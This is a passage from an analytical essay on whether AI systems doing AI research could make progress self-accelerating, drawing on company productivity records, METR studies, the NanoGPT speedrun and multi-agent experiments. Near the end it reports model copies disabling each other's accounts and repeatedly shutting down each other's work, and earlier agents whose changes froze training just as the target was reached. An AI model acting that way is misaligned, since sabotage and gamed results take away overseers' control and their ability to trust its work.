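Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI systems in place of the human researchers, which would be cheaper, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Doubling the inputs would show their relative weights but very little about σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, because substitutes and complements behave almost alike near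 the starting point. Finding a ceiling would require increasing the number of researchers many times over while keeping computing power fixed, which a company could do with AI systems but not with people.

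## What do the records of AI doing AI research show so far?

An AI company's product can do some of the work of the people who build it, so the company's records can provide evidence about the closed loop that an aircraft factory's records can't. Anthropic and OpenAI published such records in 2026. Most of their figures measure activity, such as how much code people write or how many tasks AI systems finish. The strength of the loop depends on how much faster research goes each time the AI gets better, which is harder to observe.

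### What the companies count

The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). By May 2026, Claude, the company's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the new code, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use, as they would have without AI.

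OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the research organization's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had grown too.

In October, agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

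An agent that finishes 46% of its tasks probably saves less than 46% of the labor, because somebody has to find the failed tasks and redo them. Longer tasks also need more supervision. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

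### From more code to more progress

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the company had not chosen to spend that time on those errors, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's work.

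An original calculation shows how a large increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research effort. Suppose coding has a weight of one-third in a researcher's output and the rest of the job is unchanged. With fixed exponents, eight times as much code doubles the researcher's output (8^(1/3) = 2). If researchers have a weight of one-third in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, that would increase research effort by only 26%. With weights of one-half at both steps, the increase would be 68%.

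Thomas Kwa, who works as a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is somewhat more optimistic about the first step. According to METR's *Notes*, he argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual Anthropic researchers' productivity.

Surveys avoid the problem of counting code, but the answers may be unreliable. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in it was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

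Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower between February and June 2025. It began a larger experiment that August, but many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). The developers who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR thinks the new data understate the speedup.

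### Experiments and decisions

In Anthropic's own tests, AI models have made the largest gains on tasks where someone else sets the goal. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

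In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked ordinary weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

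To test models' judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model from November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

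The rise in the models' win rate is more informative than its level. The company selected moments when the person had chosen badly, so beating that choice half the time doesn't mean a model is as good as a researcher. The judge was a version of Claude, so it may favor the same choices as the models it was judging.

### A learning curve for AI research

The closest thing AI research has to a factory learning curve comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), METR classified the first 77 records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026.

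Much of this 31-fold speedup came from catching up with existing research. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas a further 3.0 times, and inventions a further 1.6 times. But inventions became more common later, and one of them, an optimizer called Muon, has since helped train much larger models.

In *Expenditure horizon* (2026), METR estimated the human labor behind the records. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records, which together saved 9.8% of the training time, had taken them about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records, so METR raised every estimate by 58%, which gave a total of about 1,650 hours.

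Training time fell by 57% from about the nineteenth record onward, and each 1% improvement took about 16 hours throughout, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved but good ideas had become scarcer, and that the two effects roughly canceled out.

A constant cost for each percentage gain means the fishing-out parameter, β, is close to zero. METR doubts this would hold over a wider range, because training speed only slightly more than doubled during this period.

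One doubling is enough to test for steep diminishing returns but not for mild ones. If β were 3.1, as in the American economy, the hours needed for a 1% gain would have risen more than eightfold, which should show up even in rough estimates. If β were one, they would have doubled. An increase of that size might not show up in METR's estimates of hours, which are noisy and leave out work by outside researchers whose ideas the contributors used. The contest is therefore fairly good evidence that returns in this area are better than in the economy as a whole, but weak evidence that r is above one.

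When we estimate r by counting doublings of effort, the result depends on how much earlier work we include. By METR's estimates, cumulative labor rose from about 330 to 1,650 hours in the later period, or 2.3 doublings, while training speed doubled 1.2 times. That gives an r of about 0.5. But if we add, say, 3,000 hours for the earlier research that the contestants borrowed, cumulative effort rises by only half a doubling and r is about 2.5. The same problem arose with the redesigned car plant.

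The contest is also a poor test of whether computing power limits research. A training run takes less than two minutes, and the two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. One said the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power. A laboratory that has to test ideas in models costing millions of dollars could easily find the opposite.

### How far can an agent get on its own?

METR used the same contest to compare agents with people. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress, with the agent ahead on smaller budgets and the person ahead on larger ones.

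METR ran six models as agents, one run each, starting from the contest's record as of March 2026. Each run could cost up to about $10,000 over five days, including the computing power for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR repeated the measurements, their gains turned out to be random variation in training times. Their horizons were zero, while the other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

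The results for the two best models depend heavily on what a 1% gain costs when people produce it:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed speedup | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of the speedup the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if a 1% gain costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if it costs $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
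| Horizon if it costs $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR estimates that $10,000 of human labor would have produced a gain of about 4%, compared with 1.5% from the best agent. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to settings. It also rewrote the way the program loads its data, which the maintainer thought was the best idea. The maintainer would have rejected several other changes because they relied on stopping or freezing parts of the training just as the model reached the target.

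The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of their cost, while the human figure covers only labor. METR expects that a better setup would make the agents cheaper but wouldn't much increase the largest speedup they could find. Earlier agents had also contributed to the starting code, which left fewer easy improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these runs.

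These gains of 1 or 1.5% are far smaller than the 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's test, probably in large part because people had already spent almost two years removing waste from the NanoGPT code. Research at a leading laboratory involves both heavily optimized code and code with more waste left to remove, and the companies' figures don't separate the two.

### Picking the low apples

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why running an agent ten times may not give ten times the benefit, even if the agent is better than a person at a $1,000 budget. The paper compares the agent to a robot in an orchard that picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. A second robot of the same height can't reach them either.

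In the model, a share h of all possible improvements is within the agent's reach, while people can find any of them. Write P for spending on people multiplied by how fast they find improvements, and G for the same product for agents. Then

share not yet found = h × e^(−P − G) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

Spending more on agents shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change the second. The table gives an original example in which agents can reach 30% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do.

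| Budget | Found by people alone | Found by agents alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $20,000 | 18% | 26% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $50,000 | 39% | 30% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 30% |

The expenditure horizon is $34,000, but the best plan is to switch from agents to people at about $13,500, when another dollar spent on agents no longer produces more progress than a dollar spent on people. By then the agents have done work that would have cost about $25,000 in human labor, so the laboratory saves roughly $11,600. This saving occurs once, however long the project continues, because people afterward make the same percentage progress per dollar as before.

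In most models of automated research, better AI permanently raises the speed of progress. Here, each new generation of agents brings a burst of improvements, and then the agents' progress stalls until a stronger model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress could still look smooth because companies release models often, human discoveries open up new work for agents, and AI also helps people directly.

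Each burst could still help produce the next. Suppose each extra inch of reach exposes improvements that extend the next generation's reach by 0.8 inches. Each gain is then smaller than the last, and an initial gain of one inch leads to only five inches in total. If the figure is 1.2 inches, the gains grow as long as the tree stays that dense with apples. Whether AI research can sustain itself in this model depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the current models' reach, which is hard to know in advance.

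METR's runs only partly fit the model. The agents fell behind people at large budgets, as the model predicts, but the newer agents had not clearly stalled. Even as spending reached thousands of dollars, each doubling still produced roughly the same gain. With one run per AI model on one problem, we can't tell whether the agents were approaching a ceiling or progressing more slowly than people.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

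The most direct attempt to compare current AI with the threshold is the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × (growth in research effort per point) × (points per unit of growth in efficiency) > 1

They get the 15% threshold by setting r to one. Across past models, each increase in training compute by a factor of e (about 2.7) went with about 6.5 more points, and they assume that better algorithms count for as much as more computing power. Each point must then raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Equivalently, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and those points must at least double research effort.

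To estimate the actual figure, they start from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI, and take the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model from February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The match is loose because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

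An original calculation applies the same method to other gains over those 16 points:

| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop, relative to the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 14% |
| 2-fold | 4% | 28% |
| 4-fold | 9% | 56% |
| 12-fold | 15% | about 100% |

Even the fourfold gain is probably too high for this purpose, because it covers only the researchers' output. With the same weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in their output raises total research effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

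The other inputs could move the result in the opposite direction. With the highest estimate of efficiency growth, tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But since companies began to use coding agents heavily, research effort has probably been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower r.

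The average can also hide a recent change. Suppose research productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average is still 9% per point, but the recent gain is 17%, above the threshold. Something like this is plausible because agents that can finish a day's work are useful in ways earlier systems weren't. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the calibration, call it "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

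### Has progress at Anthropic sped up?

One could check whether capability is rising faster instead of estimating each step of the loop. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on staff numbers, computing power and unreleased models. They conclude in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

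The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

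If that is right, research on algorithms may have sped up more than the index did. Suppose training compute supplied half of the earlier growth in scores and its contribution has kept the same pace. If the total then grew 1.9 times as fast, the contribution from algorithms must have grown 2.8 times as fast. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the total, the contribution from algorithms would have grown 1.8 times as fast. This is again an original calculation, and outsiders can't check the assumption about training compute.

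Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Its public statements were also more cautious than its private ones. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2", but in the private version of the same report it said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

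Anthropic's staff and computing power also changed while its rate of progress doubled, so the doubling does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the results to mean that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. This estimate extrapolates from about a year of faster progress. The apple-picking model could also account for such a year if several strong AI models arrived in quick succession and each brought its own burst of improvements.

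The measured speedup is still hard to reconcile with the view that AI has contributed almost nothing to AI research. METR's NanoGPT runs seemed to support that view for autonomous agents, but they tested agents working alone on one heavily optimized program, whereas Anthropic's researchers work with newer agents on many kinds of problems.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on other tasks may be slower. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind. AI systems could therefore keep improving at code optimization, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, without improving as fast at running a business or choosing a research program.

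Developers can train models by reinforcement learning more easily when a program can score the answers than when success is vague or takes months to become clear. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Reasoning models may have caused this acceleration whether or not AI was doing the research.

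METR's latest tests show a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

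The weakness in judgment could slow the loop, since designing good tests is part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this might cause a "growth spurt" that ends early. If training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them, then making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Further improvements to that process can never make training more than twice as efficient.

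The two kinds of acceleration aren't completely separate, because a narrow one could become broad. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples or keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could also help with tasks for which training data are scarce.

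## Which limits on firms would an AI-run laboratory escape?

Companies have long used their own tools to build better tools, and none has left the rest of the economy behind. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson asked why an AI project should be different, and he and Yudkowsky debated the question in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts.

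### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson imagined an investor reading the business plan of a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to spend millions improving the tools, use the improved versions to repeat the process, and keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement do happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the world's growth rate substantially.

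The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about what computers would be used for, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

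The NanoGPT speedrun fits this description fairly well. Each record sped up training by less than 5% on average, and borrowed ideas contributed more than the contestants' own inventions. A company that worked in secret would miss much of that help. But a laboratory with a million AI researchers might contain its own large community of builders and users, if the copies differ enough to have different insights.

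Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a new resource for it or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools saved his engineers time but didn't change the brains designing the next tools, whereas an AI system that improves its own software changes the designer. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the idea and didn't see why AI systems would gain more from their earlier successes than people with tools do.

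Yudkowsky's point matters because it changes how large r must be for progress to accelerate. Suppose doubling the quality of Engelbart's tools made his engineers 10% more productive, which is about a seventh of a doubling. Then r would have had to exceed about seven. If the tools are themselves the researchers, r may need to exceed only one. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about a feedback loop several times as strong, but this doesn't answer Hanson's question about where all the small insights come from.

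### Staff turnover and forgetting

Lockheed lost experience when it laid people off, but an AI laboratory never has to lose a trained researcher. It can store a model's weights, which are the numbers that hold what the model learned in training, and a log of everything its agents did.

An AI-run laboratory has a different problem because today's models don't retain what they learn from their work. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Builds AI* that a model can use only what was in its training data or what someone supplies for the task. An agent's experience therefore survives as notes that other agents have to read, unless the laboratory trains it into the next model.

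New models also make some know-how obsolete. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* describes how that model behaves differently from its predecessor and how users should adapt their instructions and surrounding software, including for teams of agents. Similarly, defects returned at the car plant when it introduced a new version of the car. Relearning probably takes less work for a laboratory, which can update the instructions once for all copies.

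A complete memory can even hurt performance. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly improve a program for a coding contest. As the record of earlier attempts grew, the typical edit in a team of four shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and the amount of reasoning behind each proposal fell by three-quarters. When the researchers let a stalled team continue, it improved its best score by 1.4%. When they erased everything except the best program and restarted the team from it, the score improved by 9.2% at about 60% of the cost. The 9.2% gain varied a lot between runs, and all the agents used the same fairly small model. But the result makes sense if the best program already contained most of what the agents had learned, much as the car plant's knowledge was mostly in its equipment and organization.

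### Schooling and hiring

The burden of knowledge makes human researchers train for longer or specialize more narrowly. An AI-run laboratory trains a model once, and every copy starts work with the same knowledge, which is broader than any person's. If the burden of knowledge grows with every advance, it is part of the fishing-out parameter β, and removing it would raise r, which matters more than a one-time gain. Nobody knows how much r would rise, because it is hard to measure how much narrow specialization hinders research.

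Experiments with AI teams suggest that splitting knowledge among several agents can make their decisions much worse. In one test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four shared favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other models in 17 to 36%.

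*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern when each agent has only part of the input. Teams of two lost 15 to 49% of the success rate of a single agent that had all the input, and teams of fifty lost 80 to 100% on the harder tasks. An AI laboratory avoids this loss wherever one agent can take in everything relevant. However, thousands of recent experiments won't fit into one agent's working memory and are too new to be in its training data, so knowledge of the laboratory's own results would still be divided among agents.

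The laboratory does escape the decline in ability that comes with hiring more people, because the thousandth copy is as able as the first. This helps only modestly, since the earlier calculation showed that a fall in researchers' ability could explain the economy's low r only if it had been enormous. Copies also tend to have the same idea, whereas a company that hires a thousand people may find a few who are exceptional or think in unusual ways.

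### Do copies duplicate each other's work?

In an early version of one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents building a game independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other. Agents that run the same model differ only in what they have been told and seen, so they tend to make the same choices and mistakes.

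Shared notes don't necessarily prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents rewriting a software library in assembly language. Two of them added the same feature two minutes apart and got the same score. Both noticed, and one posted a note claiming its next topic so that the others would avoid it. Even so, within 13 minutes the pair had built two features twice.

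Dividing the work explicitly seems to help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares ways of organizing agents to speed up programs for graphics chips. In all seven comparisons, agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced faster programs than agents that only shared experience or that worked alone, though the advantage ranged from about 1% to 34%.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, provide some of the best data on how output changes as a team grows. They trained a model to work as an organization in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and rewarded the team for its joint result. As the team grew from one specialist to eight, the share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% to 30%. The amount of code scaled as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times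 as much as one.

That exponent makes growth look worse than it was, because it leaves out the chief executive. Zarov and colleagues note that even perfectly proportional growth would give an exponent of about 0.73 when measured this way. The table's last column is an original calculation that includes the chief executive, so the team grows from two agents to nine.

| Kind of task | Exponent, specialists only | Growth in code, one to eight specialists | Exponent, all agents |
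| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All long tasks | 0.41 | 2.3-fold | 0.57 |
| Fixed specification | 0.31 | 1.9-fold | 0.43 |
| Open-ended | 0.66 | 3.9-fold | 0.91 |

The 0.57 figure happens to match the one for British biology laboratories. If every agent worked equally long, coordination time would explain only about a third of the shortfall from proportional growth. Some of the rest may come from the tasks themselves, since a program with a fixed specification needs a limited amount of code. Output was close to proportional on open-ended tasks, where many approaches could work. Research is usually open-ended, which favors large teams, but output here was counted in lines of code, a poor measure of progress.

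The same experiments give a more direct estimate of λ, the return to simultaneous effort. On average across 12 benchmarks, the organizations scored about as well as a single agent that produced the same amount of text, and took an estimated one-third of the time. If all nine agents took part, λ was about 0.5, because they worked about three times as fast as one agent and three is the square root of nine. That is higher than the 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden assume but no higher than some estimates for people. Teamwork also seems to depend on training, since the same organizational setup lowered the scores of two other models on 12 of 16 benchmarks each.

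Results at equal budgets vary even more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total budget. The best kind of team did 81% better than one agent at financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources at once. At a planning game in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than one agent. Tan and colleagues found that four separate agents beat one agent with the same total budget on three of four tasks. The exception was improving the training of a small language model, the task closest to AI research.

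Some of the research on team size supports weaker conclusions than it seems to. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried 1 to 32 agents on web applications and found that each agent processed the least text when there were around eight. But the total amount of text kept rising as agents were added, and an agent that contributes nothing also processes very little. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula in which adding agents brings diminishing returns, but the researchers required the formula to have that property before they fitted it.

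Coordination has improved with newer models. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online game. In the groups of 80, agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while its agents also worked on shared files. All the games were bad, so the experiment measured coordination more than useful output.

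All these teams are tiny compared with the largest in use. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A huge group can evidently solve a very hard problem, but we don't know how much longer a hundred agents would have taken.

### Waiting for results

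An AI laboratory would still have to wait for its experiments. Toner and colleagues note that in many fields even the best experts can't solve a problem by thinking alone, because they need each result to decide what to try next. If a project needs 20 experiments that each depend on the one before, and each takes a week to run and a week to interpret and plan, the project takes 40 weeks. Researchers who think instantly would finish in 20 weeks, and adding more of them wouldn't shorten it further.

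Independent experiments can run at the same time if there is enough equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each of several agents controlled a real robot and tested its own ideas for training it, copying successful methods from the others. Adding agents greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable method. But each added agent came with another robot, and a laboratory can copy its AI researchers far more easily than its robots or chips.

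Simulation can replace some physical experiments, and Toner and colleagues mention automated laboratories in materials science as another way to speed up experimentation. AI research has an advantage because its experiments already run on computers, but they can still be slow and expensive. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research in which an unguided attempt could take hours and cost hundreds of dollars.

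### More researchers or better ones?

Firms grow mainly by hiring people with about the same natural ability as their current staff. An AI-run laboratory can add copies of its current model, but it can also replace them all with a more capable one.

A more capable model can match many copies of a weaker one. Anthropic had 45 cooperating agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while the same setup with Opus 4.8 found 41. If flaws found grew with the square root of the number of agents, matching the Mythos agents would take about 42 times as many Opus agents. The real multiple could be much smaller because searching for flaws is easy to divide up, and the gap between the models may be unusually large for this skill. But if none of the weaker agents can solve a problem, adding more of them may not help.

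It is less clear whether abler researchers have steeper learning curves or only a head start. Suppose one learner learns ten times as much from each unit it produces as another does. Its cost at any point is then what the other's will be after making ten times as many units. The two curves are parallel on logarithmic scales, so they have the same b. A learner with a steeper curve would pull steadily further ahead. The table gives productivity in an original example.

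| Units made | Ordinary learner (b = 0.32) | Learns ten times as much per unit (b = 0.32) | Steeper curve (b = 0.47) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 19 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | 83 | 174 | 661 |

To keep up with the steeper curve, the ordinary learner would need about 3 times as much experience at first and 650 times as much by the end. It is hard to see why the advantage per unit of experience should keep growing. This favors the view that greater ability gives a head start, after which improvement gets harder at the usual rate. Observed differences in slope, such as those between hospitals learning the same operation, don't show whether this view is right, because over a few doublings of experience a difference in earlier experience can look like a difference in slope.

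But the gap would keep growing if the less able learner got stuck, as Europeans did with the harness that choked their horses. Someone who understood anatomy and mechanics might have seen the problem after watching one horse. More experience of the same kind would not have made up for lacking that understanding. METR's NanoGPT runs are weak evidence of this, since two older models made no lasting progress while the best newer ones kept gaining as they spent more. Researchers can also discover better ways of learning, such as the scientific method, and AI systems might find others.

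If r is above one, a head start that each new model extends is enough for progress to accelerate, even if learning curves get no steeper. The slope still matters because it could change r. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls as software nears its limits, but r could rise for a while if greater ability made each experiment more and more informative. If r started at 0.8 and rose by 0.1 per doubling, progress would slow for two doublings, hold steady for one and then speed up. No one has measured this effect well, because that would require models of different ability to work on the same problem over many doublings of effort.

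Newer models coordinate better, which suggests that greater ability might also raise λ. An AI laboratory can more or less improve coordination by replacing all its models every few months, which a company can't do with its employees.

### Would the laboratory still be an organization?

Sceptics can grant that AI systems don't retire, need no schooling and keep becoming more capable, and still point out that a laboratory has organizational problems that don't depend on having human staff. It would have to decide which experiments to run on its computers, combine the work of many agents that each know only part of what is going on, and check whether a change is an improvement.

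An AI-run laboratory may even have office politics. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program into three different languages, without telling any copy about the others. The copies assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Newer models did better here too, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

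The need to check work may be harder for an AI-run laboratory to escape. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that developers could struggle to evaluate changes before those changes feed into the next round of development. The laboratory may have to wait for people to check its work carefully or risk building on mistakes.

So far people have also supplied much of the direction. In the two systems in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, agents worked out the limits of a given design and people then designed around them. In one, more than 150 attempts showed that two goals conflicted under the existing design, and a person solved the problem by adding a separate processing step afterward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, says the model is far from able to replace the company's research staff and reports no sustained doubling of the pace of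 development due to AI. METR's later estimate is compatible with this because it attributes only part of a roughly twofold speedup to AI.

Experts disagree about how long this will last. The report by Toner and colleagues comes from a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Those with strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. The report describes four ways automation could go:

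- AI does a growing share of the research, the boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold, and people drop out of the process.
- AI does a growing share, but each further advance takes so much effort that capabilities level off.
- AI speeds up some tasks, and the ones it can't do set the pace.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

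The second possibility roughly means that r is below one. The last two give sceptics their strongest case, because they could hold even if r is high. Duplication and meetings mostly lower λ, which slows acceleration without preventing it. A permanent need for people could prevent acceleration, because the number of people doesn't grow when the software improves.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the argument in advance. When models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, one camp could blame the models' limited intelligence and the other could blame the software connecting them to the computer. Each camp can also explain why a surprising trend won't last. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible.

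The report suggests measuring how much of the companies' computing power goes to experiments designed by AI systems compared with those designed by people, since this would show how far managers trust the systems' judgment. It also suggests tracking whether researchers whose tasks have been automated keep finding new ones that AI can't do.
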